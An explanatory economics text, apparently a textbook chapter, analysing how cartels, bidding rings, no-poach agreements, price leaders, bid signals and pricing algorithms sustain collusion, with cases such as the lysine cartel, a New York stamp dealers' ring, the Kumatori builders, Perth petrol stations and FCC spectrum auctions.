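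Cartels worked out long before economists did that they could discourage cheating by making members that exceeded their quotas compensate those that fell short. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country paid four dollars into a common fund for every ton above its quota and received two dollars for every ton below it. The citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995 set each company's share from its average sales over the previous three years. Members reported their sales every month to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, and Swiss auditors checked the figures. A company that exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from companies that had fallen short. At one meeting the cartel decided that Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American grain processor.

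### The lysine cartel

ADM recommended these methods to the makers of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to pig and poultry feed. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001) describes that cartel almost meeting by meeting. Three Asian producers, Ajinomoto, Kyowa and Sewon, were already fixing prices in 1990, with a "hotline" for reporting violations. In 1991 ADM and a smaller Korean producer, Cheil, entered the market. ADM's plant roughly doubled world capacity. ADM invited its rivals to inspect the plant, sold at low prices, and let them know it would rather coordinate than fight.

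In June 1992 ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa met in Mexico and agreed to raise the North American price of lysine from $0.70 a pound to $1.05 by October, but they could not agree on how much each would sell. Prices rose in America and Europe, but not everywhere, and the producers soon blamed each other for undercutting. By early 1993 prices were falling again. The producers believed that the lack of a volume agreement had helped cause and prolong the decline.

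It took them until December 1993 to settle the volumes, and Cheil joined only in March 1994.

| Producer | Proposal, July 1992 (tonnes) | Quota for 1994 (tonnes) | Share offered for 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 73,500 | 84,000 | 33% |
| ADM | 48,000 | 67,000, plus part of any growth | 27% |
| Kyowa | 37,000 | 46,000 | 19% |
| Sewon | 20,500 | 34,000 or 37,000 | 14% |
| Cheil | 6,000 | 17,000 | 7% |

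Each producer sent its monthly sales to Ajinomoto, where a manager, Kanji Mimoto, turned them into "scorecards" for the quarterly meetings (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011, *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*). Producers over their quotas had to buy from those under theirs. ADM suggested forming a working party within a European trade association as cover for the meetings. The producers attended its official sessions, then discussed prices and tonnages in a hotel suite. Other meetings had only a fake agenda.

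Cheil later told the Commission that it had given the other cartel members misleading sales figures. Ajinomoto, which kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and an internal memo read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Sewon had suspected misreporting and would accept 34,000 tonnes only if an independent auditor checked the 1992 sales on which Ajinomoto's and Kyowa's quotas were based. Those two companies insisted on using their own accountants, so Sewon held out for 37,000.

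In August 1994 Sewon announced that it wanted 50,000 tonnes for 1995, about a fifth of the market. The other cartel members tried most of the punishments economists have described. ADM threatened to push the world price down to $1.30 a kilogram, when Sewon was budgeting for $2.20. It also threatened to raise its sales in Korea, Sewon's home market, from 1,000 tonnes a year to 5,000. Kyowa suggested buying Sewon out and asked who its second-largest shareholder was. Ajinomoto offered to take 6,000 tonnes from Sewon and sell them under its own brand. Sewon lowered its demand to 46,000 tonnes but would go no further, though it kept cooperating on price and resumed its sales reports. In April 1995 the others protested that it was selling more than its share, and Sewon replied that its target would not change.

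The cartel controlled its members' sales volumes better than it controlled the market price. Harrington and Skrzypacz call the agreement largely successful, and in January 1995 the members found that their 1994 sales had stayed reasonably close to the quotas. But the European price fell from 5.00 marks a kilogram when they agreed the quotas to about 4.50 a year later, although they kept setting targets above 5.00 for most of that time. Cheap soybean meal, which farmers can use instead, and imports made cheaper by a weak dollar explain some of the fall.

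The authorities ended the lysine cartel in June 1995. An FBI search at ADM in 1992 had led the head of its lysine division to cooperate, so investigators had a source inside the cartel for most of its existence. American prosecutors charged all five companies, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Commission fined ADM €47.3 million, which the court later reduced to €43.9 million, as Agence Europe's *Fines on members of lysine cartel are reduced* reports.

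### Why members would report their sales honestly

A cartel that charges members for exceeding their quotas gives each of them a reason to lie about its sales. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's 2011 model, the system can survive this. Every member pays z for each unit it reports selling, and the other members share the payment. A seller that wins a customer from its partners therefore pays z and also loses its share of what they would have paid. With n sellers, this has the same effect as raising each seller's unit cost by nz/(n − 1).

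In the two-seller market used in experiments, if every buyer had to buy from one of the sellers, the competitive price would be 1.50, which is the unit cost of 1.00 plus a margin of 0.50. If z is 0.20, each extra sale costs a seller another 0.20 in payment and 0.20 in lost compensation. This raises the seller's effective cost to 1.40, so the price at which neither seller gains by undercutting rises to 1.90. The payments cancel out on average, and both sellers keep the higher margin.

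Sellers are still tempted to lie, since each unreported unit saves them 0.20. If members knew total demand, they could detect missing units by adding up their reports, but when demand varies, a low total could be honest. In the model, the cartel is therefore made more likely to collapse the lower the reported total is. A seller that hides a sale saves z but puts its future profits at slightly greater risk. As in Green and Porter's model, the cartel will sometimes collapse after a bad month even though everyone reported honestly.

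This works only if demand is fairly steady, since otherwise honest low reports would destroy the cartel too often. If every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, and sellers add a constant margin to their costs, the maximum must be less than n/(n − 2) times the minimum, where n is the number of sellers. Two sellers can cope with almost any variation. The limit is three times the minimum for three sellers, about 1.67 times for five, as in the lysine cartel, and 1.25 times for ten. Only unexpected changes in demand matter, and Harrington and Skrzypacz think these are usually small for bulk commodities.

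The quotas, reports and forced purchases in the lysine record match this model closely, but the threats of a price war fit less well. They came when Sewon openly demanded more, whereas in the model the risk of a price war comes from suspiciously low reports. Harrington and Skrzypacz acknowledge that cartel members rarely seem to discuss what would make them give up collusion, and assume that members understand this without saying it.

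### The Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners policed each other with a much less elaborate system. From the late 1920s they belonged to the Sugar Institute, a trade association whose weekly meetings were recorded in detailed notes. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses these notes to study what a cartel talks about. The institute standardised business practices to make price cuts easier to see, rather than fixing prices or output.

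Stigler had observed that firms often discount by changing something other than the price. A refiner could keep its list price but offer free storage or easier payment terms, and a rival would have trouble telling whether that was a price cut. If all refiners deal on the same terms, any special favour is easy to notice. The rules could never cover everything, so much of the discussion at the meetings was about what they meant, how to adapt them, and whether a particular refiner had broken them. A refiner planning something unusual could also explain it before the others took it for cheating.

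Some refiners did cheat, and the rest retaliated only in a limited way. This doesn't fit the standard models, in which nobody cheats. A plausible reason is that talking made punishment more accurate. Green and Porter's firms have to treat every bad result as cheating, while the refiners could discuss an incident before retaliating. The notes come from only one industry, though, and a cartel that operated partly in the open.

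Setting up such an information exchange took work. Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* criticises economic models for treating a trade association as a "black box" that passes on verified facts. In practice, its members have to decide what to report and how.

### When talk helps and when secrecy helps

The lysine makers could rarely verify each other's reports. In *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna offer an explanation of why such reports are still useful, using Stigler's setting of secret prices and secret sales. Sellers' sales tend to rise and fall together when they charge the same price, but less so when one of them undercuts the others.

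Suppose two sellers always have strong and weak months together when their prices are equal. They report "strong" or "weak" at the same moment, and reports that don't match start a price war. A seller that secretly undercuts its partner sells a lot every month, while the partner still has both strong and weak months. The cheat can therefore no longer use its own sales to predict what its partner will report. It can lie about its sales, but if strong and weak months are equally common, any report it makes will fail to match its partner's half the time. Awaya and Krishna identified conditions in which this kind of communication allows nearly perfect collusion, while sellers who cannot communicate must fall short of it.

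More information can also make collusion harder to sustain. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky, 2018) shows this for cartels whose members stay out of each other's home markets. Suppose each of two firms has a home market that yields 9 in a slump and 25 in a boom, with equal probability, or 17 on average. A firm that invades the other's market takes that market's profit once, and both firms earn nothing afterwards. If a firm can see demand in the other's market, it can invade during a boom and gain 25, so collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.595. If it cannot see demand, it expects to gain at most 17, so a discount factor of 0.50 is enough. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.55 could therefore collude only if they kept their sales figures from each other.

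A cartel thus wants its members to know whether someone cheated, but not to know when cheating would be most profitable. That may be one reason many cartels exchanged sales reports less often than they made sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz mention earlier theoretical work in which delayed information makes collusion more efficient. They also suggest that, more practically, less frequent payments may partly cancel out and attract less attention.

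### How long cartels last

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that modern international cartels lasted just under six years on average. Harrington and Wei estimated that cartels had a 17% chance of ending each year, which implies an average duration of about 5.9 years (1/0.17). Both figures cover only discovered cartels.

In their survey *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow concluded that cartels occasionally break up over cheating or poor monitoring, but that entry and the need to renegotiate when conditions change are bigger problems. The lysine cartel faced both problems. ADM's entry upset the original arrangement among the Asian producers, and Sewon challenged the later one by publicly demanding a larger share, which monitoring could not have prevented. Entry also helped bring down the vitamin C cartel.

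Authorities end many of the rest, sometimes because a member confesses in return for leniency. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow distinguished these endings from natural collapses and found that the risk of a cartel ending rose after 1995, when authorities stepped up enforcement against international cartels. Cartels with a compensation scheme were less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse on their own, though cartels already in trouble probably have more reason to retaliate.

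## Rings of bidders and buyers

Bidders in an auction can collude too, even though the seller or buyer who runs it sets the rules. A bidding ring keeps the price down if its members are buying and up if they are selling. Its members have to choose a winner, stop the others from bidding seriously, and share the gain so that the losers have a reason to hold back.

### A private auction before the real one

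Suppose dealers A, B and C form a ring, and a painting is worth $1,000 to A, $800 to B and $600 to C. No one outside the ring would pay more than $500. In an open auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, so if the dealers competed, A would win when B dropped out at $800. If B and C don't bid, A gets the painting for $500 and the ring gains $300.

But each dealer knows only its own valuation and might exaggerate it to win the item or a bigger share of the gain. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) describes a private auction, or *knockout*, that removes this temptation. An agent from outside the ring pays each member a fixed sum in advance and collects a sealed bid from each. The highest bidder goes to the real auction. If it wins, it pays the agent any amount by which the ring's second-highest bid exceeds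 the auction price.

Here A would pay $500 to the auctioneer and $300 to the agent, the same $800 as without the ring. A's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so A has no reason to misstate its value. The agent passes the ring's profit to the members through the fixed sums. If the ring saves $300 in an average sale, the agent can pay each of the three dealers $100 and break even.

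Equal shares also attract members who never wanted the painting. Graham and Marshall, who interviewed ring members and auctioneers, report that rings deal with this by forming smaller rings inside the larger one. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) describes an example from 1919, when British law still allowed bidding rings. At the sale of the Ruxley Lodge library, 81 London booksellers paid £3,161 for books and then auctioned them among themselves in at least four rounds. All 81 took part in the first round, then 24, then 15, then 8. The rounds raised another £10,292. The participants in each round shared its proceeds equally, so the keener buyers, who stayed for more rounds, collected more.

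### Paying with money or with future wins

Payments leave evidence, so some rings avoid them. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, compare rings with and without payments. If members can pay each other, they in effect auction the item again among themselves. If they can't, they can do no better than to all submit the same bid, which leaves the choice of winner to chance. The ring cannot find out who values the item most, because every member will claim it if claiming costs nothing.

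The difference can be large. Suppose five bidders each value the item at an amount equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000, and the seller sets no minimum price.

| What the five bidders do | Who wins | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compete | The bidder with the highest value | $167 |
| Collude without payments | A bidder picked at random | $500 |
| Collude with payments | The bidder with the highest value | $833 |

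Collusion without payments triples the bidders' gain, but that increase is only half of what they could get with payments. Identical bids are also easy to spot, and a member can win for certain by bidding slightly more than the others. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) reports that identical bids became much rarer after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted numerous cases in the mid-twentieth century.

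Bidders who meet regularly can compensate each other with future wins. If values change from sale to sale, simply taking turns is no better than a lottery, because the member whose turn it is may have little use for the item. A ring does better if a member can claim today's item by giving up a later one, since the sacrifice makes the claim believable. Hendricks and colleagues describe rings that keep a "tally sheet" so that wins roughly balance over time. They credit Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell (2001) with showing that agreements about future wins can replace both money and knockouts.

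Such a ring has to communicate before each auction, which increases the risk of discovery. Andrzej Skrzypacz and Hugo Hopenhayn showed in 2004 that bidders who don't communicate can still earn more than they would by taking turns winning, although they cannot capture the whole gain from collusion.

### Which auctions are easiest to rig

In an open auction, B has no reason to cheat A. A will bid up to $1,000, as it would without the ring, so B could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to B. The same is true of a sealed *second-price* auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A can bid its full $1,000 and still pay only $500.

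In a sealed first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so A gains from the ring only by bidding less. If A bids $510, B can bid $520 and make $280. The ring therefore needs a payment or a punishment worth at least that much to B. Marc Robinson used this difference in 1985 to argue that open and second-price auctions are easier to rig.

Hendricks and colleagues explain that a ring in a first-price auction also loses some of its gain to outsiders. When a ring member lowers its bid, an outsider sometimes wins an item that the member would otherwise have bought. Some bidders may therefore do better by staying out of the ring, which they have no reason to do in an open auction.

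An auction's vulnerability to a ring depends on details that wouldn't matter if the bidders were competing. Marshall and Marx point out in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that a ring can collect from a winner only if it knows who won. If the auctioneer hides the bidders' identities, a member can register under a second name, win the item and keep the whole gain.

Even a ring that knows who won may struggle to make the winner share. Before an American timber auction in 1985, three companies agreed that Astoria Plywood would win and that the other two would get some of the logs. Astoria won, but the companies never divided the logs as agreed. The head of Hoh River Timber, one of the other two companies, became the government's main witness.

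### The stamp dealers' ring

For at least 15 years, until July 1997, a ring of 11 wholesale dealers bought stamp collections at open auctions, mostly in New York. Before each sale, members sent sealed bids to a taxi and limousine driver, whom they paid $30 an hour plus $50 from each member active in the sale. The driver worked out who had bid the most for each lot and usually did the bidding at the auction, going no higher than the winner's sealed bid. The dealers settled their debts to one another every quarter.

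On 24 June 1997 the ring bought lot 49 at Sotheby's for $6,750.

| Dealer | Private bid | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | Pays $625.00 |
| G | $8,000 | Receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | Receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | None |

B bid $750 more than the auction price. A kept half of that difference, and B and G split the other half. G bid $500 more than B, so A kept $250 of that difference and G received the other half. J bid less than the auction price and received nothing.

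Unlike Graham and Marshall's design, this rule rewarded losers for exaggerating. If G had bid $8,400, it would have received another $200. But by bidding higher, G would have risked outbidding A and having to buy the stamps. Suppose two dealers are the only likely bidders, the seller sets no minimum price, and each dealer's value is equally likely to be anything up to $1,000. Each dealer does best by bidding its value plus a third of the gap between that value and $1,000, so a dealer that values a lot at $400 bids $600.

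Because the driver used the private bid as a limit, the exaggeration carried over into the real auction. Suppose an outsider who values the lot at $500 unexpectedly bids, and the other dealer values it at much less than $400. Without the ring, the outsider would buy the lot for $400. But the driver will bid up to $600, so the ring wins it for $500. The dealer overpays by $100, the outsider misses a gain of $100, and the seller receives $100 more than it would without the ring.

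Asker studied a year of the ring's own records, covering 1,781 lots, of which the ring won 58%. Members inflated their private bids, so Asker estimated what the stamps were worth to them, using lots for which exactly two members had bid. When the ring won one of these lots, the seller lost $27 to $37 on average. The ring lowered the price in 27% of these wins, by an average of 17%, and may have raised it in another 19%, by about 7%. The gap between the second-highest private bid and the auction price, which the inflated bids widened, suggests an average loss of $74 on these wins and a total loss of $514,900 over the year.

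In those 19%, an outsider valued the stamps more than any member of the ring did. Outsiders also sometimes overpaid for lots they won, because they had to outbid the driver's inflated limit. Asker concludes that outside bidders probably lost at least as much as sellers. The misallocation destroyed less than 1% of what the stamps were worth to the bidders who valued them most.

These results may not hold for the lots that account for most of the apparent loss. Lots with exactly two ring bidders account for only $8,920 of the $514,900 total, or less than 2%. The apparent loss averaged nearly $3,800 on the 26 lots for which eight members bid, and Asker's method could not separate real harm from exaggeration on those lots.

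Some dealers made money mainly from the payments they received when other members outbid them. D and G each received more than $21,000 from the others over the year, while E paid out $74,418. D testified that the aim was to "make money from these people as opposed to actually buying the stamps." In its early years, the ring had expelled a member for the same attitude. Asker suggests that it later tolerated weak members because an expelled dealer could have reported the ring to the authorities. A dealer who had never belonged to the ring eventually reported it.

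### How suppliers rig public contracts

Public bodies often buy through sealed first-price tenders, in which the lowest bid wins. In theory this format is harder to rig, but the same suppliers meet repeatedly, so they can use later tenders to punish a supplier that breaks the ring's agreement.

The OECD (2025) guidelines on bid rigging describe the usual methods. Losers may submit *cover bids*, which are too high to win or contain terms that the buyer will not accept. They may also stay out of the tender or withdraw. Over a series of contracts, suppliers may take turns winning, or divide up customers and regions. The winner can compensate the losers with subcontracts, cash, or payments on invoices for work that nobody did.

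How a ring chooses winners depends partly on what the buyer needs. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, rigged the yearly auctions for school milk by letting each dairy keep the school districts it already served. The other dairies bid higher than the incumbent. This is simple when the same contract comes up every year. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) explains that rings are more likely to take turns on public works, because most are one-off projects with no incumbent.

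Rotation and incumbency can also occur when suppliers compete. A builder that has just won a large contract may have no spare workers and bid high for the next one, and a dairy near a school may keep winning its contract because its delivery costs are lower. Investigators therefore need statistical tests to tell whether either pattern reflects collusion.

### The builders of Kumatori

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) uses court records to study a ring of builders in the Japanese town of Kumatori. Its members belonged to a contractors' cooperative and took turns winning public works contracts. Normally, only the designated winner estimated the cost of a project, and the others submitted cover bids. The gap between the winning bid and the next one was usually within about 1% of the most the town would pay. Economists had expected such small gaps, because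 a close cover bid stops the designated winner from raising its own bid above the agreed price.

In August 2006 the ring rigged the tender for a public housing project. The town would pay up to ¥657 million, about 17 times the average for the other projects these firms bid on. A contract that large made it tempting to break the ring's agreement, particularly for a firm that had just had its turn to win and would wait longest for another.

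The ring had designated Imakatsu Construction as the winner. Its owner, Mr. Kitagawa, also ran the cooperative. An employee of the cooperative collected the project plans from the four other bidders straight after the town handed them out, so that they could not estimate the cost. The ring normally told members what to bid two days before an auction. This time its go-between, Mr. Nishio, waited until the day of the auction and showed each of the four a slip of paper with a figure above ¥700 million, without telling them Imakatsu's bid. Imakatsu won with ¥630 million, and the others bid between ¥705 million and ¥723 million.

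Hiding the winning bid deters cheating because a loser that wants to undercut it has to guess how low to bid. Suppose a project costs 100 to build, the town will pay up to 150, and a loser's place in the ring is worth 30 in future profit. If the losers know the winner's bid, the ring can't safely set that bid above 130, because at 140, for example, a loser could undercut it and earn almost 40.

Now suppose the winner picks its bid at random and keeps it secret. It bids 150 with a probability of 60% and otherwise somewhere between 130 and 150, so that the chance of its bid being above any lower amount *b* in that range is

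$$\frac{30}{b-100}$$

A loser that bids 140 has a 75% chance of earning 40, or 30 on average, which is exactly what it would lose when the ring punished it. The same holds for every other bid in the range. The winner's average bid rises from 130 to about 145, and its average profit from 30 to 45. But the winner would earn more by always bidding 150, so the ring has to check that the winner follows the random choice. A go-between like Nishio can check this, and so can two of the losers in a ring of at least three firms. Each of the two secretly gives the winner a random number, the two numbers together determine the winner's bid, and both losers reveal their numbers after the auction.

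Randomising the bid and keeping it secret works only if the ring can punish a loser that tries to undercut the winner and fails. The town of Kumatori made such punishment possible by publishing every bid. Kawai and colleagues show that if the town had published only the winning bid and the winner's name, a ring that takes turns would have gained nothing from randomising. Public buyers could use this result when deciding what to disclose.

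Using a model fitted to Kumatori's contracts, Kawai and colleagues estimate that choosing bids at random and keeping them secret could raise the ring's profit by as much as 56%. The court record contains stronger evidence of secrecy than of randomness. It describes one auction in which the ring hid the winning bid, but Kitagawa and Nishio had decided on the figure the day before.

### Agreements not to hire each other's staff

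Employers can form a ring without holding an auction. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $150,000 a year to her employer, $140,000 to a rival firm and $110,000 to anyone else. If the two firms compete for her, the rival will offer up to $140,000, and her employer will have to match it. If the two firms agree not to hire each other's staff, her employer can keep her for $110,000. The firms don't have to agree on a wage or pay each other, because each saves money on its own staff. In effect they divide up the workers, as the Ohio dairies divided up the schools.

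The agreement can also keep people in jobs where they produce less. If the engineer's work were worth $160,000 to the rival, she would change jobs under competition but not under the agreement, and $10,000 of output would be lost each year.

In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled and agreed to stop. In a separate case brought by employees, Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel later paid $415 million. The economist Matthew Gibson estimated that the agreements lowered salaries at the companies involved by 5% to 6%.

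Members of such a ring can detect cheating more easily than the lysine producers could, because a company soon notices when a rival approaches or hires its staff. After a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, complained by email to his counterpart at Google, Eric Schmidt, and Google dismissed the recruiter.

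## High prices without an agreement: leaders, signals and pricing software

Cartels and bidding rings settle on a price by talking, or by paying someone to talk for them. Under the folk theorem, many prices would be stable, so firms that never talk have to guess which one the others expect. Guessing is easier when one outcome stands out, such as a round number or a particular day of the week. Economists call such an outcome a *focal point*. A firm can also create one by changing its price first and watching who follows.

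### How Perth's petrol stations settled on Thursday

*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) traces this process in Perth, Western Australia, using 1.6 million daily prices from 687 petrol stations. The prices come from Fuelwatch, a state scheme that began in 2001. Every retailer must submit the next day's prices by 2 pm and keep them fixed for 24 hours from 6 am. The government publishes the prices online to help drivers compare them, but this also lets each retailer see every price its rivals charge.

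Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles. Most stations would raise their prices by about 11 cents a litre, then undercut each other by a cent or so a day until prices were close to cost and a retailer raised them again. The first retailer to raise its prices loses customers to the others, so each would rather wait for another to move first. Until April 2009 the increases could come on any day of the week, and the average cycle length ranged from 7 to 35 days.

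BP, the largest retailer with 22% of stations, restarted the cycle in April 2009 after a swing in oil prices had stopped it. It raised prices across its network on Wednesdays, and the others followed on Thursdays. In August Caltex moved its increases to Fridays, and the others followed except BP, which kept raising prices on Wednesdays for four months. This left BP's prices 10% to 15% above its rivals' for two days of every week. When BP also moved to Fridays, the cycle became unstable.

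In March 2010 BP skipped its Wednesday price jump and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all jumped on Thursday, while BP went back to leading on Wednesday with only some of its stations. Ten weeks later BP skipped Wednesday again. Caltex jumped on Thursday without BP leading, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, so BP resumed leading. Byrne and de Roos interpret this as a test of which rivals would jump unprompted. When BP repeated it in 2011, Coles and Woolworths jumped on Thursday as well. BP led with fewer and fewer stations and stopped leading in August 2012, but the Thursday jumps continued.

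The retailers settled on the size of the daily cut in much the same way. BP tried cuts of exactly 2 cents in 2009 and resumed them in March 2010. By January 2012, between 67% and 94% of each big retailer's stations were cutting by exactly that amount. Six 2-cent cuts lower the price by 12 cents between one Thursday and the next, whereas stations had previously kept cutting until they were near cost. A margin that starts the week at 17 cents now ends it at 5 and averages 11, and each extra cent on Thursday raises the margin by a cent on every other day.

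BP also used its Wednesday price to show its rivals how far to raise theirs. In at least 90% of weeks, the typical price at each big rival on Thursday was exactly what BP's leading stations had charged the day before. BP's Wednesday margin rose from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012. After BP stopped leading, the retailers' Thursday prices matched less closely, but a station that was 2 cents too high usually cut its price by 4 cents on Friday to match the others again. Thursday margins kept rising, to about 19 cents by January 2015.

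The average margin in Perth over the whole week rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of that increase happened all over Australia. Margins in Perth rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents more than in other cities, or 19% to 64%, depending on the period and the weeks included.

Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out phone calls between the retailers. They take the fact that rivals followed BP slowly and unevenly as a sign that the retailers communicated through prices rather than calls. That is plausible but not conclusive, since the lysine producers met often and still took 18 months to agree on volumes. The study also complicates the usual view that similar firms collude most easily, because BP could lead due to being bigger than its rivals.

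In Melbourne, petrol retailers used prices to bargain as well as to lead. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports Byrne's later research on six retailers that shared their prices in near real time through a private platform from 2007 to 2013. BP and Coles led the increases and let Woolworths follow some hours later, picking up extra customers in the meantime. In effect, the delay rewarded Woolworths for going along. When Woolworths sought a longer delay by waiting more than the leaders would accept, they let the cycle collapse, and in one case prices stayed below wholesale cost for four weeks. The retailers took about five years to reach a stable arrangement, which raised margins by roughly 30%. Perth's retailers reached one faster, which Byrne explains by Fuelwatch's limit of one price a day, since it left no delay of a few hours to bargain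 over.

### Messages in the last three digits

Bidders in an open auction can signal to each other through their bids. From August 1996 to January 1997 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 licences for mobile phone frequencies, three in each of 493 local markets. Bidding stayed open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise any bid, and after each round the FCC published who had bid what.

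An auction like this gives bidders a reason to divide the licences between them. Suppose two identical licences are for sale, worth 80 each to A and 60 each to B. A can win both by bidding just over 60 for each, for a gain of about 40. If each bidder settles for one licence, the price stays near zero, and A gains about 80 and B about 60. But when the licences differ, the bidders first have to work out who gets which.

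*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how USWest used the last three digits of its bids to warn McLeod away from a market. Both companies wanted Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. After they had outbid each other there for several rounds, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 for 35 rounds. USWest had shown no interest in Waterloo before, and the last three digits of its bid matched Rochester's market number. McLeod bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back, then tried for Rochester once more. USWest responded by bidding $62,378 for Marshalltown, another of McLeod's markets, and McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester.

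Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 such cases of retaliation. In 23 of them the digits of the bids included market numbers, and in the other 14 they did not. The retaliating bidder won the licence it wanted in 19 of the 37 cases. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered.

The government's loss from the signals is hard to establish. The licences that bidders won by signalling sold for only $12 million to $18 million less than Cramton and Schwartz's model predicts, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But on the two blocks of licences open to all bidders, the six signallers paid $2.52 per inhabitant and everyone else paid $4.34. Some of this gap comes from Sprint, which didn't signal and paid an unusually high $6.16. After adjustment for Sprint and for differences between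 markets, the prices are $3.06 for signallers and $4.41 for the others.

Cramton and Schwartz put more weight on the second comparison because bidders retaliate over contested licences, whose prices are already high, and don't need to retaliate where the threat alone works. Still, the six bidders may have been better at finding cheap licences, and Cramton and Schwartz stress that their evidence is circumstantial. The FCC later stopped bidders from choosing the digits of their bids, but they could still retaliate without putting a signal in the digits.

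### The missing quotes on Nasdaq

Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quote one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. Investors pay the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers hardly ever used the odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8) for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. This kept the spread on those stocks at 25 cents or more, and Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

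Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day, as Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) documented in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*

*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) offered an explanation without collusion. Brokers could send an order to any dealer who had promised to match the best quote, so a dealer that narrowed its spread might gain no orders. Wide spreads could then persist despite competition, and dealers who quote wide spreads tend to use even eighths. A model based on each stock's price, trading volume and volatility correctly classified 87% of 2,486 stocks as having few or many odd-eighth quotes, compared with 66% if every stock were put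 in the larger group. Godek also found no market-wide break after the newspaper reports. The number of stocks with many odd-eighth quotes rose from 811 in May to 834 in June, in line with the earlier trend.

However, the sorting result fits both explanations. According to the Justice Department's complaint against 24 dealers, printed in the Federal Register, the convention applied whenever a dealer's own spread was 75 cents or more. Price, volume and volatility help determine that spread, so they would predict which stocks lacked odd eighths even if the dealers were colluding. Order matching can also support collusion by reducing the profit from a deviation in the incentive condition, because a dealer that offers a better price wins little extra business.

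Investigators then obtained testimony, which Christie and Schultz did not have. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that the dealers' practice "was not the result of natural economic forces". Traders testified that senior colleagues had trained them in the practice and that it was the "professional" way to trade. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) later tested whether dealers feared retaliation. Dealers could harass or refuse to trade with a rival that narrowed its spread, but only if they knew who it was. Consistent with such fear, dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously.

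Some of the experts in the dispute worked for one side. Barclay was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers when he found evidence against the dealers in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (1997). Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ Market Makers Antitrust Litigation* describes work for the dealers' lawyers that found collusion "extraordinarily unlikely". Given the testimony and the anonymous quotes, the better explanation is a shared convention backed by some threat of retaliation. Godek's argument helps explain why such a loose convention could hold among so many dealers.

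### Why faster repricing can raise both prices

Software can raise prices without a leader, a signal or a convention. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that prices may rise just because one seller changes its prices more often than another.

Suppose that, in the two-seller market used in experiments, seller 1 sets its price once a week, while seller 2's software checks that price every hour and switches to whatever price earns seller 2 the most at that moment. If both sellers set prices at the same time, seller 1 would have no reason to go above 1.473, because seller 2's price would not respond. With the software, if seller 1 raises its price to 1.64, seller 2's price rises to about 1.55, because seller 2 can now charge more and still attract customers. Seller 1 therefore loses fewer customers than it would if seller 2's price stayed the same, and it earns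 more than it would at 1.473.

| What seller 2's software does | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (both set prices at the same time) | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Picks seller 2's most profitable reply | 1.64 | 1.55 | 0.237 | 0.295 |
| Matches seller 1's price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

In the middle row, the profit index averages 0.38 across the two sellers. The faster seller charges less and gains more. The slower seller is still better off not buying equally fast software, because if both then set prices simultaneously again, its profit would fall back to 0.223.

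In this row, seller 2 always charges the price that is best for it at that moment, and it would do so even if it gave no thought to the future, so it isn't making a threat. But seller 1 keeps its price up only because seller 2 would respond to a cut, which makes this a difficult case for any definition of collusion based on how rivals respond.

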